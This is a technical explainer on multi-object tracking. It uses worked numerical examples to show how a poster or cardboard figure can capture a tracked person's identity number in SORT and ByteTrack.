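# How a static picture can capture a tracked person's identity in multi-object tracking

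## How a tracker gives a person an identity

Multi-object tracking is the task of following several objects through a video, each under its own identity number. A typical program for tracking people detects them separately in each frame, draws a box around each one, and links the boxes over time. Sometimes it also draws a box around something that only looks like a person, such as a figure on a poster. When someone with the number 7 walks past the poster, the two boxes are briefly close together, and the program may link number 7 to the poster's box. The person then walks out of view with a new number or none, while number 7 stays with the poster. This report calls such an event identity capture, and the poster a decoy.

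No one seems to have published a measurement of how often an ordinary photograph captures a passer-by's identity in a tracker. The case for taking this failure seriously rests on the rules trackers use to link boxes, which a reader can work through by hand, and on experiments with related failures, many of them deliberate attacks.

A wrong identity number matters wherever something acts on it. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, warn that in surveillance it can lead to a wrongful accusation or let a suspect escape. They also note that a self-driving car's tracker feeds a module that predicts where each road user will go next, so a mistaken number gives that module the wrong history. Borges, Garrote and Nunes (2026), in *Does Appearance Help?*, point out that service robots need a stable number to avoid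 losing the person they are dealing with in a crowd. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, list follow-me drones among the robots already at work. If a poster captured the number a drone was following, the drone would stay with the poster.

In single-object tracking, someone marks one target at the start, and the software searches each new frame for it, usually without a general detector. A decoy has to look like that particular target, whereas in multi-object tracking it only has to be mistaken for a person.

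### One frame, step by step

Most multi-object trackers use tracking-by-detection, which means they detect objects in each frame separately and then link the detections. The main alternative, which *From Detection to Association* (2025) calls end-to-end, trains one network to do both. The simplest well-known tracking-by-detection method is SORT (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, 2016), which deliberately uses simple components. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still uses SORT as its baseline.

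Each frame first goes to the detector, a neural network that returns boxes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tracker discards boxes that score below a threshold or keeps them for a later step. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a successor to SORT with a default threshold of 0.6. The score depends on the pixels in and around the box. A camera frame is flat whether it shows a person or a photograph, so a good life-size photograph can score as high as a living person. A box on the photograph is a false positive, a detection where there is no real object of that class.

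Detectors tend to return several boxes for one person, and a step with the name non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(A, B) = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes are each 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 40 × 180 = 7,200 pixels and together cover 14,400, so their IoU is 0.5.

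The trackers that Yang and colleagues compare use suppression thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8. At 0.7, both boxes in the example survive. If one box were on a passer-by and the other on a poster figure of the same size, a threshold of 0.7 would remove the lower-scoring box only while the two were within about 10 pixels of each other. A threshold of 0.3 would remove it within about 32 pixels. While that box is missing, the remaining one represents both the person and the picture.

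The tracker next predicts where each existing track should be in the current frame. A track is the tracker's record of one object, containing an identity number, an estimated position and velocity, and, in some trackers, a description of the object's appearance. A Kalman filter, an estimator that alternates between predicting and correcting, makes this prediction by assuming constant velocity. For example, a box at horizontal position 300 that has been moving 5 pixels per frame has a predicted position of 305. The filter does the same for the vertical position and, depending on the tracker, for some description of the box's size.

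The tracker then compares every prediction with every detection and enters a cost for each pair in a table, commonly 1 − IoU. Suppose two people are walking to the right, one behind the other, both a little faster than their tracks predict. All boxes are 60 by 180 pixels and have the same vertical position. The left edges of the predicted boxes are at 0 and 32 pixels, and those of the detected boxes are at 20 and 52.

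| | Detection A (at 20) | Detection B (at 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 (predicted at 0) | IoU 0.50, cost 0.50 | IoU 0.07, cost 0.93 |
| Track 2 (predicted at 32) | IoU 0.67, cost 0.33 | IoU 0.50, cost 0.50 |

The lowest single entry links track 2 to detection A, but that leaves track 1 with detection B, for a total of 0.33 + 0.93 = 1.26. The other pairing totals 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total, so it links track 1 to A and track 2 to B, and both people keep their numbers. The algorithm only minimises the total for one frame, so it will assign a person's track to a box on a poster if that lowers the total.

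Trackers reject matches with too little overlap (in ByteTrack, an IoU under 0.2), so when overlap alone decides the match, a poster can take a person's number only if it lies close to that person's predicted box. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cautions more generally that detection errors do not always become tracking errors, since the linking stage may reject detections that do not fit.

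Each matched detection then corrects its track:

corrected position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

In this one-dimensional form, K, the Kalman gain, lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the prediction is uncertain and smaller when the detections are noisy. With a prediction of 305, a detection at 309 and a gain of 0.5, the corrected position is 307, and the filter also raises its velocity estimate. The filter corrects the track this way after every match, right or wrong. After a wrong match, the track moves towards the wrong object, and the next prediction starts from there.

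### How tracks begin and end

When a detection matches no existing track, the tracker starts a new track from it, usually only if the detection's score is high. The new track then goes through a probation period. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) introduced DeepSORT, an extension of SORT that deletes a new track unless it is matched in each of its first three frames. Gammelli and colleagues give a looser rule, which requires M matches within the last N frames.

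Bewley and colleagues included probation in SORT to keep false positives from becoming tracks. It filters out a false box that appears for only a frame or two, but a poster detected in every frame passes as easily as a person does. Benchmark results also give little reason to make probation stricter. When Yang and colleagues shortened it from three frames to two, tracking improved slightly on all three of their datasets. On MOT17, a standard collection of pedestrian videos, the score rose from 68.09 to 68.26 on HOTA, a measure out of 100 that balances detection against linking.

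The baseline tracker in that survey matches established tracks to detections first and gives tracks on probation only the detections left over. This is meant to stop short, noisy tracks from interfering with good ones. But when a poster has just come into view, its track is still on probation. If a passer-by's own box is missing in that frame, the passer-by's established track can be matched to the poster's box before the poster's track is considered.

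A track with no match can coast instead of ending immediately, which means the filter keeps predicting its position without correction while the uncertainty grows. ByteTrack keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, or one second at 30 frames per second, and leaves them out of its output during that time. The original SORT ends an unmatched track almost immediately, so a person who reappears gets a new number.

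Longer coasting helps a tracker keep a person's identity while something hides them, but it can also add false positives. Wojke and colleagues ran SORT and DeepSORT on the same detections from the MOT16 benchmark, allowing tracks in DeepSORT to coast for up to 30 frames. Identity switches (changes in the number given to one real person) fell from 1,423 to 781, while false positives rose from 8,698 to 12,852. In the output, they found that most of the false positives came from sporadic detector responses to static parts of the scene, and that the long coasting time made these join the trajectories of real objects more often. They rarely saw tracks jump between false alarms and more often saw fairly stable, stationary tracks.

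That is close to identity capture, and it happened in benchmark footage with no attacker involved. However, the evidence is only a visual impression. Wojke and colleagues did not count how many trajectories picked up a false box, and what they call "static scene geometry" may not mean pictures of people.

### Comparing appearance

So far the tracker has used only the position and shape of boxes. Many trackers also compare numerical descriptions of appearance, which is called re-identification, or re-ID. A second neural network turns the part of the image inside each box into a vector, a list of numbers. Training pushes vectors from the same person together and vectors from different people apart. The network in DeepSORT was trained on more than 1.1 million images of 1,261 pedestrians and produces 128 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length 1.

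For two such vectors r and s, the cosine distance is 1 − r·s, where r·s is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Vectors that point the same way have distance 0, and vectors at right angles have distance 1. For example, if the vectors had two entries instead of 128, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would have r·s = 0.8 and a distance of 0.2.

A track covers many frames, and the tracker has to keep some record of what its object looked like in them. DeepSORT stores the vectors from the last 100 matches and uses the smallest distance between the new detection and any of them. One good match is enough, which helps when a person turns round and again resembles an earlier view. BoT-SORT, by Aharon, Orfaig and Bobrovsky (2022), in *BoT-SORT*, keeps a single running average instead:

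new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × vector of the matched detection

Only high-confidence detections enter the average, because crowding and blur spoil the vectors. Each update reduces the old appearance's share of the average by 10%, so after seven updates it makes up less than half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Either record depends on correct matches, because the tracker takes each new vector from the box it has just linked to the track.

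Trackers differ in how much they rely on this distance and how they combine it with position. The distance measures resemblance, so it is less useful when the people in view look alike. Yang and colleagues tested matching by appearance alone and by position alone. On MOT17, where people look distinct, the HOTA scores were nearly equal, at 68.53 for appearance and 68.62 for position. On DanceTrack, a set of videos of dancers who look alike and move unpredictably, appearance scored 31.59 and position scored 60.17.

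### What the number records

An identity number records a chain of matches. A box has the number 7 because the tracker linked it to an earlier box with that number, and so on back to the detection that started the track. No step in the tracking loop establishes who the person is, or even that there is a person. Recognising faces or other biometric features could in principle tie the number to a particular person, but Wang and colleagues list reasons why a tracker often cannot do this, including privacy, low resolution and camera angle. One wrong link is therefore enough to start a capture, provided that later matches continue the chain from the wrong box.

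A person's number can change in several ways besides identity capture. Two people may cross and swap numbers. Someone may stay behind a pillar for longer than the tracker keeps lost tracks, then come out with a new number while the old one disappears. One person's number may also pass to another real person, which Wang and colleagues call ID transfer. Capture differs from all of these because the old number ends up on something that is not a person, such as a poster, which will not move.

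The usual way of counting errors obscures the difference. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) defines an identity switch as a correct detection of a real object that has a different number from the previous correct detection of that object. This definition does not take into account where the old number went. If a passer-by loses number 7 to a poster and then becomes number 12, that is one switch, just as it would be if the passer-by had been hidden behind a pillar. If the passer-by leaves without being detected again, there is no switch, and the boxes on the poster count as false positives. Any number of captures can therefore leave the count of identity switches low if the person is never detected again.

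## A poster beside a walking person: SORT frame by frame

SORT compares only the position and shape of boxes, so a reader can work through a capture by hand. Bewley and colleagues left appearance out to keep the tracker simple and fast. They also relied on better detectors to remove detection errors rather than making the tracker robust to them. This approach is poorly suited to pictures of people, because a detector that gets better at finding people may also get better at finding them in photographs.

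### The rules

For each track, SORT stores seven numbers:

[u, v, s, r, u̇, v̇, ṡ]

The box has its centre at horizontal position u and vertical position v, an area of s, and a width-to-height ratio of r. The dotted letters are the changes in u, v and s per frame. SORT treats r as constant, so it gives r no rate of change. To predict the next frame, the filter adds each rate to its quantity and leaves the rates unchanged. It does this separately for each track and does not account for camera movement.

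Bewley and colleagues do not say what minimum IoU they required for a match. In the copy of the SORT code included in the software library livecellx, the default minimum is 0.3, and every unmatched detection starts a new track. A new track starts with a velocity of zero, which is correct for a poster but not for a walking person, and with a large uncertainty about that value. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, points out that a fast-moving object may not overlap its own new track in the next frame, especially at a low frame rate.

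In the code, a track continues through one frame without a match and ends at the second consecutive frame without one. Bewley and colleagues ended tracks this quickly because constant velocity predicts real movement poorly and because finding people again after a gap was outside the scope of their work.

People therefore often lose their track numbers, even when there is no poster. In the MathWorks example, SORT had reached track number 45 by the end of a video with 16 pedestrians. Some of the extra numbers may have belonged to false positives, but several went to people SORT had already numbered.

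Other versions of the tracker keep unmatched tracks for longer. Roboflow's *SORT*, part of a current software library, keeps them for 30 frames by default, as does a copy of SORT in the ByteTrack code on Hugging Face. This setting affects how long a track lasts, whether it belongs to a person or a poster.

### How close the poster must be

Suppose that the boxes on a person and a poster are both 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, at the same height in the image, with one d pixels to the side of the other. They share an area of (60 − d) × 180 and together cover (60 + d) × 180, so for any d up to 60:

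IoU = (60 − d) / (60 + d)

With a minimum IoU of 0.3, the tracker accepts a match when d is at most 42/1.3, or about 32 pixels. This is the capture distance for boxes of this size, a little over half a box width. If the person is 1.7 metres tall, 32 pixels is about 30 centimetres at the person's distance from the camera. The tracker measures the capture distance from the predicted box, which may not be where the person is.

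For SORT to match the poster figure to an accurately predicted track, the figure must also look at least 55% as tall as the person and at most about 1.8 times as tall. If two boxes have the same shape and centre, and one is k times as tall as the other, with k below 1, their IoU is k². A figure that looks half as tall as the person therefore has an IoU of at most 0.25 with the person's box, which is too low for a match.

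For duplicate removal at a threshold of 0.7, the same formula gives a distance of 18/1.7, or about 10.6 pixels.

### The example

In this constructed example, a person walks to the right at 4 pixels per frame, or about 1.1 metres per second at 30 frames per second, an ordinary walking pace. The poster is at position 0. In frame 0 the person is at −12, and the track has the correct position and velocity. The detector has not fired on the poster in the last few frames, so the poster has no track. From frame 1 on, the detector fires on the poster, and whenever duplicate removal has to choose between the person's box and the poster's, the poster's box has the higher score.

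A real Kalman filter recalculates its gains in every frame. The filter here uses fixed ones. It corrects the position as described earlier, with a gain of 0.5, and the velocity with a gain of 0.1:

corrected velocity = old velocity + 0.1 × (detected position − predicted position)

From frame 1 to frame 5 the two boxes are less than 10.6 pixels apart, and only the poster's box remains.

| Frame | Person at | Boxes left | Predicted position | Matched box | Corrected position | Corrected velocity |
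|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | person | −12.0 | person | −12.0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −8 | poster | −8.0 | poster | −4.0 | 4.80 |
| 2 | −4 | poster | 0.8 | poster | 0.4 | 4.72 |
| 3 | 0 | poster | 5.1 | poster | 2.6 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 4 | poster | 6.8 | poster | 3.4 | 3.53 |
| 5 | 8 | poster | 6.9 | poster | 3.5 | 2.84 |
| 6, person detected | 12 | both | 6.3 | person | 9.1 | 3.41 |
| 6, person missed | 12 | poster | 6.3 | poster | 3.1 | 2.21 |
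| 7, after the miss | 16 | both | 5.4 | poster | 2.7 | 1.67 |

In frame 1 the track's predicted box is at −8 and the poster's box is at 0. Their IoU is 0.76, so the tracker accepts the match, and the filter raises its speed estimate to account for the jump. After that the poster's box stays at 0 while the predicted box keeps landing ahead of it, so each correction moves the track back and lowers its estimated speed.

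In frame 6 the boxes are 12 pixels apart, and the detector keeps both. The track's predicted box is 5.7 pixels from the person's box and 6.3 from the poster's. Its IoU is 0.83 with the person's box and 0.81 with the poster's, so the person narrowly keeps the track. The poster's unmatched box starts a new track.

If the detector misses the person in frame 6, the tracker matches the track to the poster again, and the next predicted position is 5.4. By then the person is at 16, which is 10.6 pixels from the prediction, while the poster is only 5.4 pixels from it, so the tracker picks the poster even though both boxes are available. The person's box starts a new track, which under the code's rules first appears in the output in frame 10. The old track's number stays in the output throughout because that track had a match in every frame.

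### Who is in front

The example ignores the fact that a person and a poster at the same place in the image cannot both be visible. Someone who walks in front of a wall poster hides it, so the detector detects only the person, and the person's track continues normally. The table fits a picture between the camera and the walkway, such as a cardboard figure or an advertisement on a glass partition. The missed detection in frame 6 is then likely, because only 12 of the 60 pixels of the person's box are outside the poster's box.

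Bewley and colleagues considered this kind of crossing for two tracked people. They say that when one covers the other, the detector finds only the person in front. The tracker matches the detection to that person's track and leaves the covered person's track unmatched and unaffected. This works only if the object in front has a track. If it is an untracked poster, the covered person's track is the only one nearby, so the tracker matches it to the poster.

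### Why the track stays on the poster

After frame 7 the filter keeps receiving a box at position 0. The velocity falls to 1.24 in frame 8, 0.64 in frame 10 and 0.30 in frame 12. With these gains, the remaining error is multiplied by about 0.7 each frame, so it roughly halves every two frames. The person moves 4 pixels further away each frame. By frame 12 the person is at 36 and the track's prediction is 1.4. That gap is wider than the capture distance, so SORT could no longer match the track to the person even if the poster's box disappeared.

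The new track makes it even less likely that the old track will return to the person. In frame 8, the old track's predicted position is 4.4 and the new track's is 16, while the poster is at 0 and the person is at 20. Matching the old track to the poster and the new track to the person gives a total IoU of 1.74. Swapping them gives 1.17, so SORT keeps the old track on the poster.

Velocity decay is useful when a real person stands still. Chen, Huang and Cho (2026) used it deliberately in a robot that tracks building workers (*Dynamic Object Detection and Tracking in Construction*). When a worker stopped and the system had no new match, it kept updating the filter with the last known position, so the estimated velocity converged towards zero and the track survived. A filter that receives only positions cannot distinguish a track on a worker who has stopped to lay bricks from one that has moved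 onto a photograph.

Several successors of SORT repair the filter after an occlusion, but their repairs do not fit this case well. *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022) describes how SORT's velocity estimate is slow to change direction, which causes trouble when a person turns while hidden. Its remedy is that when a track is matched again after a gap, the tracker draws an imaginary path across the gap and runs the filter along it. In the example the track has a match in every frame, so the remedy would never start. The slowness even helps the person here, because the old velocity carries the prediction far enough forward in frame 6.

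*Mesh-SORT* (2023) stores a track's recent velocities and restores an earlier one when an occlusion happens. Even if a tracker recognised the occlusion and held the velocity at 4 throughout the example, this would only partly help, because the wrong matches would still shift the estimated position. The prediction in frame 6 would be 7.5, which is more clearly on the person's side. But after one missed detection, the prediction in frame 7 would be 7.75, still slightly closer to the poster at 0 than to the person at 16.

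### How much depends on the settings

In frame 6, the prediction is only slightly closer to the person than to the poster, and this depends on the gains. With the noise settings in the SORT code, the gains settle near 0.65 for position and 0.06 for velocity. Using those values in the same example moves the frame 6 prediction from 6.3 to 5.4. The poster is then 5.4 pixels away and the person 6.6, so the track stays on the poster even though the detector has never missed the person. The velocity decays more slowly with these gains, by about 10% per frame, but the person still walks away much faster than the track follows.

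The threshold for duplicate removal matters even more. Ultralytics, which makes the widely used YOLO detectors, now documents a default of 0.5, while an earlier version of its documentation on DagsHub gives 0.7. At 0.5, the tracker has only one box whenever the person and the poster are less than 20 pixels apart, which lasts nine frames for this walker instead of five. If the track is correct just before those frames, the first prediction after them, with the simplified gains, is 3.5. The person is at 20 by then, so the track stays on the poster by a wide margin, again without a missed detection.

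Ultralytics also offers a mode for its YOLO26 detector that does not remove boxes because they overlap. If the detector found both the person and the poster, both boxes could then be kept at any distance. This would prevent the capture in the table if the person remained visible, but it would not help with someone hidden behind a cardboard figure.

### A poster with its own track

Now suppose the detector has detected the poster all along, so the poster has an established track at position 0 with zero velocity. Everything else is unchanged, and the only box in frame 1 is again the poster's. The poster's track has an IoU of 1 with this box, and the person's track, predicted at −8, has an IoU of 0.76. The tracker assigns the box to the poster's track and leaves the person's track unmatched.

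The outcome depends on how long the tracker keeps the person's track. With the rule in the original code, the track ends in frame 2, and the person reappears on the other side as a new track with a new number. The poster does not take the old number. With a lifetime of 30 frames, the person's track coasts past the poster at 4 pixels per frame. It reaches position 12 in frame 6, exactly where the person reappears, so the person keeps the number.

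In frame 3, the person's coasting track and the poster's track both have a predicted position of 0, so IoU alone cannot separate them. If the tracker happens to match the poster's box to the person's track, little changes. The box is exactly at that track's predicted position, so the track's velocity stays at 4. In frame 4, its predicted position has moved away from the poster, and the poster's own track fits the box better again.

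The two tracks are also unlikely to swap numbers when the tracker has both boxes. If the boxes are the same size and at the same height, and the poster's track is exactly on the poster, a swap can at most equal the total IoU of keeping the numbers as they are, wherever the person's track is. This isn't guaranteed with real boxes, which vary in size and shake by a few pixels, but a steadily detected poster has a track that fits it better than any passing track does.

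SORT's code matches all tracks to detections in a single assignment, including tracks still on probation. A poster's track can therefore keep its box from being assigned to another track as early as the frame after it begins, unlike in trackers that match established tracks first.

### A poster that flickers

A poster is more likely to capture a person's identity when the detector finds it only some of the time. In the original SORT code, the poster's track ends after two frames without a detection, and the next box on the poster can then match any track whose predicted box overlaps it enough.

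If the detector finds the poster with probability q in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance that a given frame contains a poster box without a track is q(1 − q)². This chance is about 0.2% for a poster detected in 95% of frames, and it peaks at about 15% for one detected in a third of frames. These numbers are only a rough guide, because light and viewpoint change slowly and detections in neighbouring frames are therefore not independent. The danger is still greatest at an intermediate detection rate.

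A stricter probation period can make it easier for a poster to capture a person's identity. Under DeepSORT's three-frame rule, a poster that is detected only intermittently may never get an established track with its own ID, which leaves its box available to match a person's existing track.

Flicker also lets an ordinary wall poster capture a person's identity. A person who walks in front of the poster hides it for several frames, which is long enough for the original SORT to delete the poster's track. When the person moves on, the poster reappears without a track, close to the tracked person. If the detector misses the person in that frame, the tracker can match the person's track to the poster.

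Whether one such mistake is enough depends on the distance. Let the person be D pixels past the poster when the detector misses them, moving away at s pixels per frame, and let a and b be the position and velocity gains. After one wrong match, the next prediction is D(1 − a − b) + s, and the person is at D + s. The prediction is closer to the poster if:

D > s / (2(a + b) − 1)

With gains of 0.5 and 0.1 and a speed of 4, D has to be more than 20 pixels but within the capture distance of 32. If the person is at 24, the wrong match moves the track back to 12 and slows it to 1.6. The next prediction is 13.6 and the person is at 28, so the poster is closer to the prediction by less than a pixel. With the gains from SORT's code, any distance from about 9 to 32 pixels is enough. A poster close behind the person is less likely to capture the track than one further back, because a small error causes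 only a small correction.

The formula also implies that slower movement increases the risk of capture. A person standing still next to the poster has s = 0, so one missed detection is enough for a capture at any distance within range. At 10 frames per second, the same walker moves 12 pixels per frame. With the simplified gains, D would have to exceed 60, which is outside the capture distance, so a single miss could not cause a capture after the person has passed.

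A longer track lifetime can lower or raise the risk. If tracks last 30 frames without a match, the poster's established track survives while someone walks in front of it, and is there to match the poster's box when it reappears. But the tracks of lost people also survive longer. Suppose someone disappears behind a pillar 100 pixels before the poster and stops there. Their track coasts on at 4 pixels per frame, comes within the capture distance after 17 frames, and stays there until the tracker deletes it. If the detector fires on the poster during that time and the poster has no track of its own, the person's track matches the poster's box. This could be one cause of a pattern that Wojke and colleagues noticed in DeepSORT's output, where false boxes on static parts of the scene joined the trajectories of real people.

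### What capture needs

Under SORT's rules, a poster can capture a person's identity only if the tracker has a box on the poster that isn't matched to a better-fitting track. That box must be close to the person's predicted position and similar in size. The person's own box must also be missing for long enough that the next prediction is closer to the poster. This can take one frame or several, depending on the gains, the speed and the distance.

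Missing boxes are common enough for this to matter. On the sequences Bewley and colleagues used for validation, SORT's output covered only 49.5% of the annotated pedestrian boxes, and the results Bewley lists alongside the code range from 42.5% to 77.5% between sequences. Those figures come from Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, but Wang and colleagues say that current detectors still often miss an object or merge two boxes when objects are close together, which is where capture can happen. A box can also be missing because the detector found the person but gave the box a score too low for SORT, though ByteTrack would still use it.

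The last condition is that nothing else in the tracker rejects the match. SORT rejects a match only if its IoU is below a minimum. Some later trackers also check whether the match is statistically plausible given the predicted motion, and others compare appearance.

The closest measurement for SORT comes from Wang and colleagues, who filmed pairs of real pedestrians crossing paths, with no attack, and counted how often one person's number ended up on the other. With SORT, this happened in 6% to 8% of the crossings filmed from a rooftop and 15% to 16% of those filmed from a car. In simulated crossings where the tracker was given exact boxes, the rate was 0% for the view from above, and 15% and 6% for the two views from a car, so numbers can pass between people even when the detector makes no mistakes. These rates can't be used to estimate what happens with posters, because both people moved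 and the detector was right to put a box on each of them.

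## ByteTrack and the half-recognised picture: what false positives do

In the SORT examples, the detector either found the poster or missed it. But a faded, cropped or badly lit picture of a person may get a middling confidence score, such as 0.4. With a threshold of 0.6, SORT would discard that box. ByteTrack keeps it and can use it to continue an existing track, but not to start a new one. The picture can therefore take over the identity of a person who is already being tracked.

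### Why detectors fire on pictures

A person detector learns from labelled images which visual patterns are associated with people, such as a face, clothing or the outline of a body. A photograph of a person reproduces most of these patterns, and a dressed mannequin also has a body's shape and depth. A reflection shows a real person, so it moves, unlike a poster.

Face detectors also detect faces printed on clothing. Ige, Kolade and Kolade (2023), in *Enhancing Border Security and Countering Terrorism Through Computer Vision*, built a border-control prototype that looks up every face it finds. The only false positives they report are faces printed on clothes, but they don't give a count. Such prints are less of a problem for a tracker that follows whole bodies, because they are small. A printed figure a third as tall as the wearer, with the same proportions, has an IoU of at most 0.11 with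 the wearer's box, which is too low for a match in SORT or ByteTrack. A life-size poster is large enough to match, but the prototype's results don't show how often a person detector would mistake one for a person.

### The trade-off in choosing a threshold

A higher score threshold removes most false boxes. *Moving Like a Human* (2026), which describes a system for tracking people from small drones, reports a test on 4,200 frames without people. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector produced 0.338 false boxes per frame, about one every three frames. At 0.5 it produced one every 83 frames, and at 0.7 it produced none.

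Filtering out false boxes can also remove real people. *OpenVeil* (2026) presents a tool that obscures people in video before its release, and few people in its test footage are fully visible. Even with thresholds chosen in their favour and false boxes allowed in 20% of frames, no single detector covered more than 128 of the 172 people. OpenVeil used a second model to check one detector's candidates, and covered all 172 with false boxes in 3.3% of frames.

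ByteTrack has no second model. It uses the tracks themselves to decide which doubtful boxes to believe.

### Two rounds of matching

ByteTrack first matches high-score boxes to tracks, then tries to match low-score boxes to some of the remaining tracks. Zhang and colleagues give the main defaults, and the rest are in *byte tracker*, a copy of the code on Hugging Face. The distances in the table show how far sideways a box 60 pixels wide can be from a track's predicted box of the same size and still match it.

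| Score | Tracks the box can continue | Minimum IoU | Distance | Can start a track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | any established track, including lost ones | 0.2 | 40 pixels | yes |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | any established track, including lost ones | 0.2 | 40 pixels | no |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | established tracks matched in the previous frame | 0.5 | 20 pixels | no |
| below 0.1 | none | – | – | no |

The tracker discards any low-score box that it can't match to a track. A track with no matching box becomes lost, and for the next 30 frames only a high-score box can bring it back.

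*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a defence against attacks that slow trackers down, explains that a low-scoring box often contains a person who is partly hidden, blurred or cut off by the edge of the image. Such a box is too doubtful to create an identity but may be good enough to maintain one.

Zhang and colleagues also expect the low-score round to filter out background, because a false box normally has no track nearby. That works for a tree at the edge of the image, but a picture beside a walkway regularly has tracks nearby, and the rule cannot distinguish it from a half-hidden person.

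The low-score round ignores appearance by design, even in trackers that compare it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that blur and occlusion make appearance unreliable in low-score boxes. On their MOT17 validation videos, with overlap used in the high-score round, comparing appearance in the low-score round produced 231 identity switches, while using overlap in both rounds produced 159. Ignoring appearance improves tracking on average, but then nothing in this round checks whether a picture looks like the person whose track it continues.

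### A picture that scores 0.4

In this example, the boxes are again 60 by 180 pixels, the picture is at position 0, and a person walks to the right at 4 pixels per frame. The picture scores 0.4 in every frame, so it never has its own track. The person scores 0.9 when the detector finds them. In frame 0 the person is level with the picture. The detector then misses them for several frames, perhaps because the picture is a cardboard figure or is on a glass panel in front of them.

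In frame 1, the person's track has no high-score box to match. The track had a match in frame 0, so it enters the low-score round. Its predicted position is 4, which gives an IoU of 0.88 with the picture's box, so the tracker accepts the match. The table continues the example with the simplified filter gains used for SORT.

| Frame | Person at | Track's predicted position | Distance from person |
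|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 24 | 3.8 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 32 | 2.3 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.2 | 38.8 |
| 11 | 44 | 0.9 | 43.1 |

The detector may find the person again in frame 6, when the predicted box is much closer to the picture than to the person. If SORT had both boxes, it would keep the track on the picture. ByteTrack returns the track to the person because the person's box scores 0.9 and the picture's box is not in the high-score round. ByteTrack can do this up to frame 10. In frame 11 the person is more than 40 pixels from the prediction, so their box starts a new track.

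Ten missed frames, a third of a second at 30 frames per second, therefore make the loss permanent. The filter gains hardly affect this number, which is also ten with the gains from SORT's code. The ByteTrack code makes the limit slightly stricter by multiplying the IoU by the box's score in the high-score round. For a person whose box scores 0.9, this reduces the distance to about 38 pixels, and nine missed frames are enough with the simplified gains.

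Where the person is when the missed frames begin matters more, because the outcome depends on how far they have walked past the picture. Seven missed frames are enough if the first comes when the person is 16 pixels past the picture, but it takes fourteen if the first comes 12 pixels before it.

Without the picture, the track would coast, and the person could be missing for 30 frames and still keep their number. The picture does harm by matching the track in every frame, so the track slows to a stop instead of coasting.

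### Where the low-score rule protects people

A weakly detected picture can take the track only in the first frame where the track has no better match. If the picture is more than 20 pixels from the predicted box then, the track becomes lost and the picture can no longer take it. A person moving at 4 pixels per frame is within 20 pixels of the picture for about eleven frames.

The layout of the scene therefore matters. Suppose people walk behind an advertising panel 140 pixels wide, with a life-size figure in the middle. A person is completely hidden while still 40 pixels from the figure. If the detector loses them by then, their track coasts past the figure without being captured. If the figure is instead at the end of the panel where people disappear, the detector may lose them within 20 pixels of it. They then stay hidden behind the rest of the panel long enough to make the capture permanent.

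The picture's box also cannot remove the box of a clearly visible person, because duplicate removal keeps the box with the higher score. A person at 0.9 is kept even if a picture at 0.4 overlaps them. But a half-hidden person might score only 0.3, and the picture's box would then remove theirs if the two overlapped enough. If both boxes remain with low scores, ByteTrack chooses between them only by how much each overlaps the track's predicted box. Once the track has followed the picture for a few frames, that prediction will usually overlap the picture more.

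A difference in size also gives some protection. For boxes with the same shape and centre, a minimum IoU of 0.5 requires the figure to look between 0.71 and 1.41 times as tall as the person. SORT's minimum of 0.3 allowed a range of about 0.55 to 1.8 times.

The picture may also lose a captured number. If the detector misses a weakly detected picture for a single frame, the track becomes lost, and the picture cannot reclaim it with a score of 0.4. If the picture is detected in 95% of frames, independently from frame to frame, the first miss takes 20 frames on average. The number does not return to the original person, who by then probably has a new one. The old track stays near the picture for up to 30 more frames, and a different person who appears there without a track can take it.

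### Scores close to the thresholds

A picture that scores 0.65 is more dangerous than one that scores 0.4. In the Hugging Face code, it still cannot start a track, but it enters the high-score round alongside the person's detection, where it can also be matched to lost tracks. With the IoU weighted by score, it can match a track up to about 32 pixels away. In the example, the picture keeps the track after only four missed frames, because its weighted IoU with the predicted box in frame 5 is 0.56, against 0.53 for the person.

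A higher score can make the picture safer again. If the picture reaches 0.7 in one frame and stays above 0.6 in the next, it gets its own established track. Low-score boxes can then continue that track, which protects passers-by as it did under SORT. The worst case is a picture whose score stays just below what it needs to get its own number.

Implementations of ByteTrack set that limit differently. In the version in BoxMOT, a collection of trackers, any box above 0.45 is high-score and can start a track. Roboflow used a default of 0.25 in a version it has since deprecated, so a picture that scored 0.4 would be a high-score box there. OpenMMLab, which develops open-source vision software, documents a threshold of 0.7 for new tracks, but its code applies that threshold only when the tracker has no tracks or the frame has no boxes. Otherwise, any unmatched box above 0.6 starts a track.

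An operator who copies the published thresholds therefore cannot assume that they will treat the same picture in the same way.

### What the rule gains

Zhang and colleagues reported a large benefit for such a simple change. On their MOT17 validation videos, identity switches fell from 291 with SORT to 159 with ByteTrack. MOTA, a standard accuracy score based on tracking errors, rose from 74.6 to 76.6. They also added the method to nine other trackers, and identity switches fell in all nine. With CenterTrack's detections, for example, switches fell from 528 to 144 when ByteTrack's matching replaced the original method.

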